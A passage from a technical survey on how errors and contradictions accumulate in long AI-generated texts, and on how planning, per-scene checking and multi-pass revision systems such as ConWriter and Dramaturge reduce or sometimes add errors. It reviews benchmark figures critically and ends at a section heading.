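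The strongest models of 2026 still lose accuracy on some longer tasks. In *ExeWorldBench* (2026), models write code for 3D scenes in which each event has to set off the next. On one task, GPT-6 Astra's score with a 13-step chain was about a fifth of its score with short chains. The score fell much less when the model ran through Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding harness.

### How many tokens really matter

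The strongest theoretical objection to LeCun's formula is that most tokens carry little risk. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, divide tokens into a few key ones, such as factual claims and logical connectives, and a large majority that grammar and the nearby text almost determine. With k key tokens among n,

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

where e_key and e_non are the error rates for key and other tokens. They cite earlier work in which about 9% of tokens depended meaningfully on distant context. They expect e_non to approach zero as the text gives the model more to go on.

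Suppose that e_key is 1%, e_non is zero and a text of 1,000 tokens has 90 key ones. The chance of a correct text is then about 40%, compared with 0.004% if every token carried the same risk. What happens at 10,000 tokens depends almost entirely on how k grows:

| Growth of the key tokens | Key tokens at length 10,000 | Chance of a correct text |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to length | 900 | 0.01% |
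| With the square root of length | 285 | 6% |
| With the logarithm of length | 120 | 30% |
| No further growth | 90 | 40% |

Arbuzov and colleagues hypothesise that k, the number of key tokens, grows slowly with length, because even a book draws on a limited body of knowledge. They acknowledge that nobody has measured k and both error rates together on one test. Their evidence even counts against the hypothesis, because if 9% of tokens are key at every length, k grows in proportion to length and the decay is still exponential, though about eleven times slower.

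Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, reaches a conclusion much closer to LeCun's. Majumdar counts an output as acceptable if it stays within some tolerance of a reference answer, which can allow for paraphrase. For an output of L tokens,

P(acceptable) ≤ γ(L) × e^(−εL).

Here e is about 2.718, and ε is the minimum chance of an error at each step. The factor γ(L) is at most 1, and shrinks as earlier errors make later ones more likely. Even if γ(L) is 1 and ε is only 0.1%, the chance of an acceptable text at 1,000 tokens is at most 37%.

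The bound does not require independent errors, but it depends mainly on the assumptions that each step carries a risk of at least ε and that later tokens never undo an earlier error. Arbuzov and colleagues deny that most tokens have such a minimum risk, and they are probably right, since a word like "the" can seldom ruin a report by itself. But if key tokens appear at a steady rate, the average risk still has a minimum and the decay is still exponential.

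A report probably keeps requiring new decisions, because each section brings new figures, names and references, so k should grow roughly with length. A long argument from a few premises might need fewer new decisions as it goes on. Neither paper fits its formula to the success rates of real models at different lengths, so this remains a matter of judgement.

Majumdar also argues that errors spread further in some texts than others. In code, a token depends mostly on its neighbours, while in a poem it may depend on almost everything. Scientific prose falls in between, with strong links within a paragraph and a few long ones, such as citations. This is a sensible description of the survey report, but the measurements behind it cover only 32 tokens of each output. The mathematical guarantee for code is also weak, because it limits the extra decay only to no worse than exponential, which Majumdar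 notes is true of any text.

### From sums to documents

The probability of making no errors is the right measure for a calculation, because one wrong step usually ruins the answer, but a report with one wrong figure is still mostly usable. If a model makes one serious error every 2,000 tokens, a 20,000-token report will have ten on average and about a 0.005% chance of having none, but an editor who finds the errors can fix them.

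Errors also spread less widely in a report than in a running sum, where a mistake carries into every later total. In the survey report, a wrong reply rate in section 5 affects the word "half" in section 9 but not a description of how the researchers chose their questions. A model that has the source can also look up the original figure again instead of relying on what it wrote. Contradictions may still become more common as a text grows, since there are more earlier statements to contradict.

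Self-conditioning is harder to avoid in a document. The thinking models in Sinha and colleagues' test may have done well partly because they ignored their earlier answers, but a model writing section 9 can't ignore section 5, because the two have to agree. If section 5 contains a mistake, a careful model may repeat it to keep the sections consistent, much as Serval's model continued from the wrong count. Comparing the sections will then not reveal the mistake.

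A language model also gets no error message when it makes a mistake in prose, which can make the mistake harder to correct. *ASIWorld* (2026) tested AI agents in a simulated survival world. Most agents eventually recovered when the software rejected a command, but they were much worse at remembering details over long periods when no error message prompted them.

Revision offers a kind of recovery that the formulas leave out. Majumdar shows that a perfect checker can slow the decay by correcting the text as the model writes, but doubts that such a checker could judge an unfinished poem, whose quality depends on words not yet written. A reviewer of a finished draft can read the whole poem before judging it. Once the reviewer has found a mistake, the harness can correct the file and remove the old draft from the context, so the model continues from a clean history. But each edit can add new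 errors, which can build up over many edits.

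## Contradictions between distant passages in long generated texts

A program can check every total in a running sum, but a 9,000-word story has no answer key, so someone has to notice that two passages, perhaps thousands of words apart, can't both be true. *Lost in Stories* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed attempt so far to count such errors, using a test called ConStory-Bench. Fiction suits this purpose because the model makes up the facts, so a checker mostly needs only the story.

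### How ConStory-Bench works

The test has 2,000 prompts, each asking for a story of 8,000 to 10,000 words. Li and colleagues used o4-mini, an OpenAI model from 2025, to turn material from seven public collections into prompts. One prompt asks for a story about a pizza shop manager in rural Alaska who makes a late delivery and runs into a moose. In 751 prompts, the model being tested starts from only a premise. In the others, it continues an opening (432), expands an outline (422) or fills in the middle between a given beginning and end (395).

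The errors fall into five categories, with 19 subtypes.

| Category | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Timeline and plot | Dates, durations, causes, dropped plot lines | A label dates a donation to 1983, but a character remembers it happening in the late 1970s |
| Characterisation | Memories, knowledge, skills | A student who rarely speaks stands up and boasts to the whole class |
| World-building | Rules, customs, geography | A lady in Victorian London takes out an iPhone |
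| Factual detail | Appearance, names, numbers | A man has blue eyes, and later emerald ones |
| Narrative style | Point of view, tone | The narration switches from "I" to "he" within a scene |

If the survey report said "half" in one section and "600 of 1,000" in another, that would be a factual error.

The checker, which also runs on o4-mini, uses a separate prompt for each category to extract passages from the story that might conflict. It then compares the passages in pairs and judges whether each pair is contradictory. For every contradiction, it gives a reason, names the type of error, and quotes the evidence with its position, so a reader can check the judgment against the story.

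Longer stories have more room for errors, so the main measure is a density:

density = errors ÷ (words ÷ 10,000).

A story of 8,000 words with two errors has a density of 2.5. A model's score is the average over all its stories.

### Results for models from 2025 and earlier

| Model | Errors per 10,000 words | Average length in words | Detected errors per story |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 0.113 | 9,050 | 0.09 |
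| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.520 | 8,929 | 0.37 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.537 | 6,237 | 0.27 |
| Grok 4 | 0.670 | 2,765 | 0.19 |
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 0.711 | 1,241 | 0.09 |
| Kimi K2 (September 2025) | 1.300 | 3,227 | 0.34 |
| MiniMax-M1 | 3.447 | 1,442 | 0.38 |

The checker found about one error in every 11 stories by GPT-5. Factual and timeline errors were the most common for nearly every model, and made up about 85% of the total for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Most models made more errors when they started from a bare premise. Claude's error density was 0.67 on those prompts and 0.387 when it continued an existing opening. Systems that write in several steps had no clear advantage, with error densities of 0.674 for SuperWriter and 1.033 for DOME.

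Many models wrote far less than the prompts asked for. GPT-4o had as few errors per story as GPT-5, but its stories were about a seventh as long. Li and colleagues therefore also rank the models on each prompt by words ÷ (1 + errors), so a longer story scores higher than a shorter one with the same number of errors. GPT-5 comes first on this measure too.

Averaging over stories also gives very short ones a lot of weight, since a single error in 500 words is a density of 20 errors per 10,000 words. LongAlign-13B, whose stories were mostly under 1,000 words, has a density of 3.664, but dividing its average number of errors by its average length gives only about 1.2.

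Some of the paper's numbers are inconsistent. GPT-5's average rank is 2.80 in the text but 3.05 in the main table. The main table lists Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.305, but another table lists Gemini 2.5 Flash at 0.305 and Pro at 0.302. These differences are too small to matter much. The checker's reliability matters more, because every system in the main table averages less than one detected error per story.

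### How reliable the checkers are

To test their checker, Li and colleagues had a model write 200 stories with 1,000 deliberate errors. The checker found 550 of them, and 88% of the errors it reported were among those planted. It was weakest on narrative style, where it found 35% of the errors.

If natural errors were as easy to find as planted ones, the real number would be about 1.6 times the reported number. The real number is probably higher than that, since a model that plants an error is likely to make it fairly obvious. The 88% may be too low, because the calculation counts any accidental contradiction in those stories as a false alarm.

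Two professional web novelists also looked for the planted errors and did much worse. They found an average of 13.9% according to the paper's table, or 17.1% according to its text. This is a weak human baseline for Li and colleagues' conclusion that the checker is more reliable than human judgement. Each writer got a dollar per story and went through all 200 in two days, which leaves little time to compare distant passages.

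The paper prints five contradictions to show what the checker can do, but three of them may be false alarms. In one, a narrator has been hitchhiking since the age of 21, "a full decade before the millennium turned", and later says it has been about six years. Both statements can be true if the hitchhiking began around 1990 and the story takes place around 1996, but the checker treated the first as ten years of hitchhiking. In another, a narrator who lives under a ruined opera house describes a night when it was full of life, which could be a memory. In the third, the checker reports a change of point of view because a paragraph with an "I" also describes a trembling cabin. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the checker can't distinguish a mistake from a deliberate contradiction, such as one that sets up a surprise ending.

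*Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* (Wan and Chen, 2026) used 100 of the same prompts with newer models and a different judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Wan and Chen point out that the released code for ConStory-Bench counts how many of the 19 error subtypes appear at least once, so a story in which three characters change eye colour gets one error for appearance, not three.

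Their results for stories of about 10,000 words, written in a single response, are much worse than those of the 2025 models:

| Model | Subtypes of error per 10,000 words | Contradictions per 10,000 words |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 6.2 | 9.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 5.4 | 8.0 |

The higher scores probably come from the change in judge and instructions, not from models getting worse. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) also tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash on prompts from ConStory-Bench in *ConWriter*, a paper about a system that checks each scene as it writes, but they kept o4-mini as the judge. They report a density of 0.66 for stories of about 12,000 words. The same model scores more than nine times as high with the other judge and its modified instructions. The tests also differed in the number of prompts and somewhat in story length, but those differences can hardly explain a gap this large.

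The wording of the instructions alone greatly affects how many errors a judge finds. Wan and Chen told their judge to report only errors that come after a marker in the text. They ran it twice on the same 20 stories, once with no marker and once with every chapter marked, and checked the reports by hand. Marking every chapter nearly tripled the number of reports without making them noticeably less accurate, and raised the share of confirmed problems that the judge found from about 38% to about 91%.

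The stricter judge overcounts contradictions, however. When Wan and Chen planted 120 blatant contradictions, it reported all of them, even when the two statements were about 101,000 words apart. But it listed each one under about four subtypes on average, so 9.3 reported contradictions may come from far fewer separate mistakes. It also reported problems in 79% of 24 inserted pairs of statements that didn't contradict each other, mostly because the inserted sentences didn't match the story's style.

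The true rate for these models is therefore very uncertain. Comparing systems under the same judge is safer, and GPT-5's lead over the other 2025 models is large enough to probably be real. A density of 0.113 still doesn't mean a reader would find only one contradiction in ten GPT-5 stories.

### Length

Li, Guo and colleagues found that the number of errors rises roughly in proportion to the length of the text. The correlation between length and errors was much weaker for some models, at 0.478 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 compared with 0.973 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp.

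When a text doubles in length, its density of contradictions less than doubles. A text twice as long has about four times as many pairs of statements, so the density would double if every pair were equally likely to conflict. One likely reason it doesn't is that most details in a story never come up again.

However, the models in that test largely chose their own lengths. Li, Yang and colleagues instead required at least 3,000, 6,000 or 12,000 words, with 20 stories per model at each length. Seven of the nine models that wrote without ConWriter had a lower error density at 12,000 words than at 3,000. GPT-5's density, for example, fell from 0.314 to 0.204. Li, Yang and colleagues suggest that the small sample, differences between models, and a few errors being spread over more words may explain this.

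The underlying error counts are small. GPT-5's figures correspond to about two detected errors at the shorter length and five at the longer. Across all nine models, the published averages imply about 36 detected errors in 180 short stories and 68 in 180 long ones. The long stories were about three and a half times as long but had less than twice as many detected errors.

The judge may be partly responsible for this. Wan and Chen found a similar pattern when their judge read whole stories by an early version of their own system. The average number of reported contradictions rose from 3.7 at 20,000 words to 9.3 at 100,000, only two and a half times as many in five times the text. Wan and Chen argue that a judge can't list every contradiction in such a long text. Counting subtypes would also make the total grow more slowly with length, because a second error of the same subtype isn't counted.

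To avoid this problem, they asked the judge to report only errors in roughly the last 10,000 words, while checking those words against everything before them. The table shows the results for a system that writes chapter by chapter from an outline and a running summary. The table leaves out abandoned plot lines, which the judge counted over the whole story.

| Length of story | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, errors per 10,000 words | GPT-5.6 Luna, errors per 10,000 words |
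|---|---|---|
| 10,000 words | 8.49 | 5.79 |
| 20,000 words | 10.21 | 7.78 |
| 50,000 words | 10.25 | 7.43 |
| 100,000 words | 10.64 | 7.43 |

At 10,000 words, the judge covers the whole story, including the opening chapters, which have little earlier text to contradict. This may explain part of the rise between the first two rows. From 20,000 words on, the density hardly changes, although the amount of earlier text grows about ninefold.

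This is better evidence for a constant density than the original study, but it applies to a system that is given a summary of the earlier chapters instead of their full text. A model with the whole story in its context may behave differently. At a constant density, a 100,000-word book would still have ten times as many contradictions to find and fix as a 10,000-word story.

### Position and uncertainty

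Li, Guo and colleagues also recorded where each contradiction appears and how far it is from the fact it contradicts. Geographical contradictions had the widest average gap, 31% of the story's length, or about 2,800 words in a 9,000-word story. Contradictory dates were similar, at 29.7%. Changes in point of view had a gap of only 4.7%, so checking neighbouring paragraphs would catch many of them, but catching the other two kinds requires searching the whole text.

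The paper says that contradictions cluster between 40% and 60% of the way through a story. Its table of average positions for seven subtypes supports this only weakly. Only two of the averages fall in that range, four are between 34% and 40%, and the average for changes in point of view is 12%. An average near the middle also doesn't show that errors cluster there, since errors spread evenly through a story would average 50%.

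The figures for single models are even less certain. GPT-5's density of world-building errors implies only about five such errors across its 1,990 stories, which is too few to show where its geographical contradictions tend to appear.

Wan and Chen describe a contradiction between chapters 13 and 38 of a 100,000-word story by GPT-5.6 Luna. In the story, a videotape gives false memories to people born after 1990, so birth dates matter to the plot. A Dr. Vale says in chapter 13 that she was born in 1961. The running summary later put her birth at "approximately 1963", and the model turned this into an exact date, 6 February 1963, in chapter 38.

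Li, Guo and colleagues measured the uncertainty of two small Qwen3 models, as entropy, while they wrote. Entropy was 19% higher in passages with errors than in the whole text for the 4-billion-parameter model, and 12% higher for the 30-billion-parameter model. The researchers suggest that high entropy could trigger a check during writing, much as it triggers rewriting in Tang and colleagues' decoding method.

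That is plausible, but the comparison with the whole text is not very informative. A model's entropy is usually higher when it writes a name, a date or a number than when it writes "of the", even if it gets the detail right. A better test would compare wrong details with correct ones. Entropy is also unlikely to catch a case like Dr. Vale's, where the model may have given the year a high probability because it was in the summary.

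### Reports

Li, Guo and colleagues tested only English fiction, and they note that technical documentation and academic writing have their own conventions. Some of the same errors probably occur in reports, which contain many numbers. In Wan and Chen's tests of stories written in a single response, contradictory numbers were the most common error subtype for both models, at about 1.6 per 10,000 words.

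*ReportLogic* (2026), a study of the logic of AI-written research reports, found the same problem in reports that often lost comparisons with others. The figures in these reports tended to be reasonable individually but hadn't been reconciled with each other. The finding comes from a close look at bad cases, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

*TVIR* (Ma, Bai and colleagues, 2026) compares nine whole research systems on 100 report-writing tasks. GPT-5.2 counted the factual and logical contradictions within each report and converted the count into a score out of 100. Manus-1.6 did best with 92.4. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 84.0 with web search, but 76.2, the lowest of the nine, when it ran inside the researchers' own system, TVIR-Agent.

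Ma and colleagues suggest that longer and more detailed reports are harder to keep consistent. Their scoring may contribute to this pattern, because it appears to count contradictions without dividing by length, so a longer report can score worse even with the same number of contradictions per word. They compared their automatic scores with human judgements, but report the agreement for overall text quality, not for contradictions.

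The way TVIR-Agent writes may also contribute to contradictions. The agent writes one section at a time, and for each new section it receives the titles, summaries and subheadings of the earlier ones, but not their full text. If a summary leaves out a figure, the agent can't easily keep the next section consistent with it.

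## Planning, drafting, reviewing and rewriting in several passes

The usual remedy for contradictions between sections is another pass, in which a model reads the text and writes a critique, a set of edits or a new version.

Researchers had developed most of the parts of multi-pass writing by 2023. Re3 (2022) planned a story, drafted it in pieces and edited the pieces for factual consistency. PEER (2022) learned from Wikipedia's edit history to plan an edit, make it, explain it and repeat. In Self-Refine (2023), one model wrote a text, criticised it and rewrote it. RecurrentGPT (2023) wrote a paragraph at a time and updated a written memory after each one.

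### The loop, step by step

A full version of the loop has seven steps, though few systems include them all.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | The request and any sources | An outline | The outline fixes conclusions before the research is done |
| Draft | The outline, recorded facts and nearby text | One section | The section contradicts text the model can't see |
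| Record | The new section | An updated list of facts, terms and unfinished business | The list omits or distorts a detail |
| Review | The whole draft | A list of problems, with quotations | The reviewer misses a real problem or reports a false one |
| Choose | The list of problems | Changes that don't conflict, in order of importance | A small fix blocks a larger one |
| Rewrite | The draft and the chosen changes | A new draft | The model spoils text that was right |
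| Stop | The old and new drafts | A final text, or another round | The loop ends too early, or continues until it does harm |

Drafting and recording alternate until every section is written, and then the last four steps repeat. In the survey report, the record would show that 600 of 1,200 people replied. When the user corrects 1,200 to 1,000, the harness can update the record first, and the reviewer can then check "50%" and "half" in the draft against it.

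Some systems use only the first two steps. *AgentWrite*, the pipeline in *LongWriter* (2024), asks a model for an outline with the content and word count of each paragraph, has it write the paragraphs in order and joins them without revising them. It was designed to produce longer texts than the models of the time could write in one response. *WebWeaver* (2025) compared writing a research report section by section with writing it all at once, and the section-by-section reports were better on every measure.

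The form of the record also matters. A free-text summary got Dr. Vale's birth year wrong. Wan and Chen's system, NSTAgent, instead keeps separate entries for characters, past events and what still has to appear in the story. Its advantage over free-text memory grew as the stories lengthened from 10,000 to 100,000 words.

### Checking each scene before writing the next

While drafting, Li and colleagues' story-writing system, ConWriter, keeps one record of things that should stay fixed, such as the rules of the story's world, and another of things that change, such as where each character is. Before each scene, it lists what must already be true, what the scene must make true and what the scene must not do.

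Suppose that Anna gives Ben the only key to a cellar. Anna must have the key before the scene, Ben must have it afterwards, and the scene must not have Anna lock the cellar after handing the key over. Once the model has written the scene, ConWriter adds up the violations:

V = V_pre + V_post + V_forbid + V_facet.

The first three terms count violations of the three lists, and the last covers broader errors, such as those in dates, characters and style. If V is zero, ConWriter accepts the scene and updates the record. Otherwise the model rewrites only the faulty sentences, and ConWriter checks the scene again, up to a set number of attempts. ConWriter also estimates how uncertain the model was about each sentence, and checks risky scenes more.

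Li and colleagues tested ConWriter with three models on 20 prompts from ConStory-Bench, comparing it with direct writing and with DOME, which has an evolving outline and a memory but doesn't check every scene the way ConWriter does. The table gives detected errors per 10,000 words, averaged over the three models.

| Minimum length | Direct writing | DOME | ConWriter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 words | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.06 |
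| 6,000 words | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| 12,000 words | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.17 |

DOME did worse than direct writing in four of the nine combinations of model and length, so an outline and a memory don't reliably help by themselves. ConWriter never did worse, but the counts are small. At 12,000 words, the averages work out to roughly 26 detected errors in 60 directly written stories and 15 in ConWriter's. ConWriter also checks for the same five categories of error that the benchmark scores, which probably favours it.

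On five of the prompts, ConWriter used about 3 times as many tokens as direct writing with Qwen3.5-Plus, 8 times as many with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 13 times as many with GPT-5.4 nano. Using a stronger model, GPT-5, didn't make the loop more dependable. With GPT-5, ConWriter cut the error density from 0.31 to 0.07 at 3,000 words, but it didn't reliably finish at 6,000 and 12,000 words. After many reported violations, GPT-5 sometimes left the errors in place, or fixed them but missed the required length.

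A loop also needs a rule for text that never passes its checks. ConWriter leaves the failed scene out of the story, which can create a gap in the plot. Another story-writing system, described in *MUSE* (2026), returns the last revision when the attempts run out, even though it has a known fault. The harness should notify the user in either case.

### Reviewing the whole text before its parts

*Plug-and-Play Dramaturge* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that reviews a finished script for faults in the whole story, then for faults in each scene. Four reviewers, all running on the same model, first read the whole script for engagement, character, theme and narrative. Another component merges their suggestions, ranks changes that affect many scenes above local ones and drops those that conflict. Four more reviewers then go through each scene, and the whole-script plan overrides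 any suggestion that contradicts it. This order avoids polishing dialogue in a scene that the new storyline will change.

Dramaturge revises the storyline until a round adds less than one point on a 100-point quality score. It then locks the storyline and revises the details, stopping after three attempts without a gain of at least one point.

Xie and colleagues ran it on 100 scripts with GPT-4.1 mini as the reviser and Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge. They also removed each review in turn:

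| Version | Whole-script score | Scene score |
|---|---|---|
| Original scripts | 55.2 | 54.5 |
| Revision without either review | 68.3 | 72.9 |
| With scene review only | 72.2 | 74.7 |
| With whole-script review only | 74.7 | 78.3 |
| With both reviews | 84.6 | 90.0 |

Scene review alone adds 3.9 points to the whole-script score and whole-script review alone adds 6.4, but together they add 16.3, so each seems to make the other more useful.

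Without this structure, GPT-4.1 mini reached only 68.8 when it received all the instructions in one prompt and revised under the same stopping rule. Forcing this reviser and the other simpler ones to continue for as many rounds as Dramaturge lowered their final scores, which Xie and colleagues attribute to new inconsistencies from uncoordinated changes.

The gain over the original scripts is probably somewhat inflated, because the same kind of score that measures the result also determines when the loop stops and which version it keeps. The human ratings are better evidence. Professional scriptwriters preferred Dramaturge's scripts to Gemini 2.5 Pro's revisions in 58% to 66% of comparisons, depending on which quality they were judging. Each round takes about 51% more model calls than a single-pass method, and the system usually needs about six rounds, so it makes around nine times as many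 calls in total.

Reviewers in *MUSE* similarly link each problem to a scene and a quotation, but send problems that affect the whole story to a separate story-level revision. After the scenes are finished, another review covers how a reader would experience the assembled text.

### Treating a research report as a draft

A draft can also show what a report writer still needs to find out. *Deep Researcher with Test-Time Diffusion* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at Google that writes a first draft mostly from what the model learned in training. The system then writes a question about a gap in the draft, searches the web for an answer and revises the draft, repeating this cycle up to 20 times. Finally, it writes the report from its plan, the answers and the revisions.

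The system is named after diffusion models, which also work on a whole text over several steps, but it runs on Gemini 2.5 Pro and involves no diffusion training.

Han and colleagues added the system's parts one at a time and had a judge compare each version's reports with those of OpenAI Deep Research. The table shows how often each version won.

| Version | 205 research questions | Business questions (DeepConsult) |
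|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with a search tool | 35.0% | 19.6% |
| Plan, search, then write | 39.4% | 24.5% |
| The same, with several competing versions of each part | 60.9% | 59.8% |
| The same, with a draft revised after each search | 69.1% | 74.5% |

The third version helped most. In it, the system writes several plans, questions or answers, has a model criticise each, revises them and merges the results. Revising the whole draft added another 8 to 15 points, partly because it improved the research. With a draft, the system asked questions that covered more new topics, and it did better after nine steps than the version without a draft did after all 20.

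The judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, compared the reports on helpfulness and comprehensiveness. Han and colleagues checked its judgments against human ratings but did not count contradictions, so their results provide little evidence about consistency between sections.

### What planning prevents and what revision repairs

A plan can prevent organizational problems, such as two sections on the same topic or a term that appears before its explanation. Details that the model makes up as it drafts can still contradict each other, because they aren't in the plan.

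The evidence that planning alone improves a text is mixed. In *LongWriter-Zero* (2025), a model trained to think before writing a long text in one pass ended up outperforming one trained to write directly. But the first model was also instructed to review and refine its work, so its thinking may have included some revision.

*A Multi-Framework Comparison of Outline Stages in Long-Form Generation with LLMs* (2026) evaluates SuperWriter (2025), a method that trains a model to plan, write and refine. On one set of criteria, SuperWriter had the highest score for single pieces, 6.83, but scored 5.89 on whole books. On another set, the method with no planning ranked first for clarity and coherence. Each average in that comparison is based on only three results, so the ranking could easily change.

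ConWriter's ablation, a test that removes one part at a time, comes closest to separating the two. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash and a minimum of 3,000 words, the results were:

| Version | Errors per 10,000 words | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|
| Direct writing | 1.07 | 4,517 |
| ConWriter without the changing record | 0.75 | 6,738 |
| ConWriter without the checks on each scene | 0.68 | 7,724 |
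| ConWriter without the uncertainty estimates | 0.55 | 7,616 |
| Full ConWriter | 0.13 | 3,643 |

The version with planning and a record but no checks made about a third fewer errors per word, and the full system removed most of the remaining errors. The direction of these results is believable, but the exact shares are unreliable because the incomplete versions wrote about twice as much as the full one, and the full version's score corresponds to a single detected error in 20 stories.

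The two also overlap in models that revise before they answer. *R2-Write* (2026) trains a model to reflect and revise as it reasons, and reports gains on creative writing, research reports and expert translation.

### Why a second pass may not help

To improve a text, a reviewer has to notice an error, work out the correction and leave everything else alone. The last part is difficult because most of a decent draft is already right. Suppose 10 of a report's 500 claims are wrong. A reviewer that fixes half of the wrong claims but introduces errors into 1% of the right ones removes five errors and adds about five.

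A model that reviews its own writing may also still hold the belief that caused an error. Huang and colleagues (2023) found that models often failed to correct their own reasoning without outside help. Tyen and colleagues (2024) found that models struggled to find reasoning errors but could correct them when told where they were. This fits with GPT-4 recognising its own false explanations in a separate conversation, because the researchers had already picked out the claim for it to check.

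*Multi-Turn Evaluation of Deep Research Agents Under Process-Level Feedback* (Sabharwal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on research agents, which search the web and write reports with citations. The study used 50 tasks, each with an expert's checklist, and ran three models in the same harness. In one test, an agent received its first report and a general request to improve it. In another, it received two rounds of feedback on gaps in its research. Scores are out of 100.

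| Model | First report | After self-review | After feedback | After more feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 37.8 | 40.2 | 53.1 | 54.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 44.8 | 44.9 | 56.2 | 51.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 57.2 | 56.7 | 65.4 | 69.4 |

Self-review produced almost no net improvement. DeepSeek-V4-Flash met 199 checklist items that it had missed before but failed 198 that it had met. All three agents did more research than the first time, so access to outside evidence wasn't enough unless they knew what to look for.

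However, the feedback was unusually good. It came from a model that had seen which checklist items the report met and missed. The feedback didn't quote the checklist, but it drew on the same one used to score the revision. Few users could give advice so closely matched to the scoring criteria.

The second round of feedback shows why repeated revision can make drafts worse. Before that round, GPT-4.1 had met about 1,190 items and was missing about 810. It then fixed 27% of the missing items and lost 24% of the ones it had met, gaining 219 and losing 281. Better drafts have more items that a careless rewrite can lose, so the losses outnumbered the gains even though the rate of loss was lower.

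Sabharwal and colleagues blame the harness, which rewrote the whole report each time. In the last round, GPT-4.1 kept only 27% of its citations and less than 2% of its five-word sequences. DeepSeek-V4-Flash kept 54% of its citations and 27% of its five-word sequences. It lost only 9% of the items it had met, but its last round used about 1.6 times as many input tokens as its first.

In one task, GPT-4.1 had to analyse the finances of CME Group, which runs financial exchanges. After feedback, it found some missing figures but also replaced a correct net income figure with a wrong one and left a $500 million note out of the company's debts. The score fell from 14.0 to 10.1.

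### Feedback on one point and losses elsewhere

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-shot Writing*, tested five research agents, including OpenAI's and Perplexity's, with models from 2025. In most settings, the agents made more than 90% of the changes that the feedback requested, but they also damaged content that the feedback didn't mention. After a request to add or correct one thing, the report got worse on an average of 31% of the checklist items it had covered. After a request about format, such as adding bullet points, it got worse on an average of 21%, although such a change shouldn't affect the content.

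Citations suffered too. After a general request to reflect and revise, Perplexity's agent returned a report with no citations 68% of the time.

Over several rounds of feedback, the agents consistently made about 90% of the latest changes requested, but Perplexity's agent lost many of the earlier ones. By the fourth version of a report, only 66% of all the fixes requested so far were still in place, even though the earlier feedback remained in the context.

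These results seem to conflict with the large gains that Sabharwal and colleagues found, even though both studies tested GPT-4.1 mini in the same harness. The amount of feedback probably explains much of the difference. Chen and colleagues usually named one missing item, while Sabharwal and colleagues described two or three broad areas for improvement. When Chen and colleagues put more requests into one message, coverage rose and the agents did less damage. It makes sense to send corrections together if every round of rewriting loses something.

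They also tried two remedies on two of the agents. One turned the feedback into a step-by-step edit plan, and the other gave the revision to a separate model, Qwen3-30B, with a search tool. The table shows the share of covered items that got worse after a request about content.

| Agent | No remedy | Edit plan | Separate reviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research | 29.6% | 16.1% | 10.7% |
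| DR Tulu | 25.6% | 14.1% | 9.5% |

Some of the damage may be noise, since an automatic judge can grade the same passage differently twice. But using a separate reviser cut the damage by almost two thirds, so noise is unlikely to explain most of it. Neither remedy solved the problem with citations. The share of OpenAI Deep Research's cited claims that their sources supported fell by 30.4 points from the first report with the separate reviser, and by 22.2 points without it.

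Neither study included the strongest models of late 2026, which may preserve more of the text. But a mostly correct text contains more correct material to damage than errors to fix, so even these models would need a very low rate of damage to improve it over many rounds.

### Better sentences or a better document

A reviser may improve a text's sentences without improving the document as a whole. In *RLDE*, Parkar, Marimuthu and colleagues (November 2026) asked whether their trained editor improves the whole document. The editor learns by reinforcement learning, trying edits and receiving a reward for good ones. The reward depends on readability, grammar and how predictable the text is to a language model, with penalties for changing the meaning or deleting too much.

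A scheduler picks the paragraph with the worst grammar and readability. The editor then goes through the paragraph's sentences and inserts, deletes or replaces a few words in each, or leaves it unchanged. For example, it changes "very extremely bad" to "poor".

Parkar and colleagues tested it on 350 essays, mostly by learners of English. Their main measure of coherence turns each sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and averages the similarity of neighbouring sentences:

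C = (1/(n − 1)) × Σ cos(sᵢ, sᵢ₊₁), with i running from 1 to n − 1.

Here n is the number of sentences, sᵢ is the list of numbers for sentence i, and cos is 1 when two lists point in the same direction. A second measure compares the sentences on either side of each paragraph break in the same way.

| Version of the essays | Neighbouring sentences | Paragraph breaks | Human rating of flow, out of 5 |
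|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.612 | 0.548 | 2.8 |
| GECToR, a grammar corrector | 0.645 | 0.562 | 3.9 |
| RLDE | 0.724 | 0.665 | 4.4 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023 version) | 0.738 | 0.672 | 4.6 |

Parkar and colleagues conclude that RLDE improves the document as a whole. They left both similarity measures out of the reward, so the editor wasn't trained to raise them directly. Human readers also preferred the edited essays. RLDE has only about 163 million parameters and came close to GPT-4, but GPT-4 dates from 2023 and is a weak standard by now.

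But the editor can't restructure an essay, because each edit changes at most five tokens within one sentence, and no action moves a sentence or merges two paragraphs. The essays average only 245 tokens, so they contain few of the links between distant passages that make a long report hard to revise. Correcting the grammar would make such an essay flow better even if its order stayed the same. Parkar and colleagues attribute part of the gain to giving the editor the whole document, but they ran no ablation without it.

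The similarity of neighbouring sentences is also a weak measure of structure. An essay that repeats one sentence ten times gets a perfect score. Reversing the order of all the sentences leaves the score unchanged, because every sentence keeps the same neighbours. "Half of them replied" and "60% of them replied" are probably very similar by this measure, although they contradict each other. If the survey report has 300 sentences, moving section 6 before section 3 changes only three of the 299 neighbouring pairs, so the score would barely change, even if the move broke a reference.

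## Moving sections and updating every passage an edit affects

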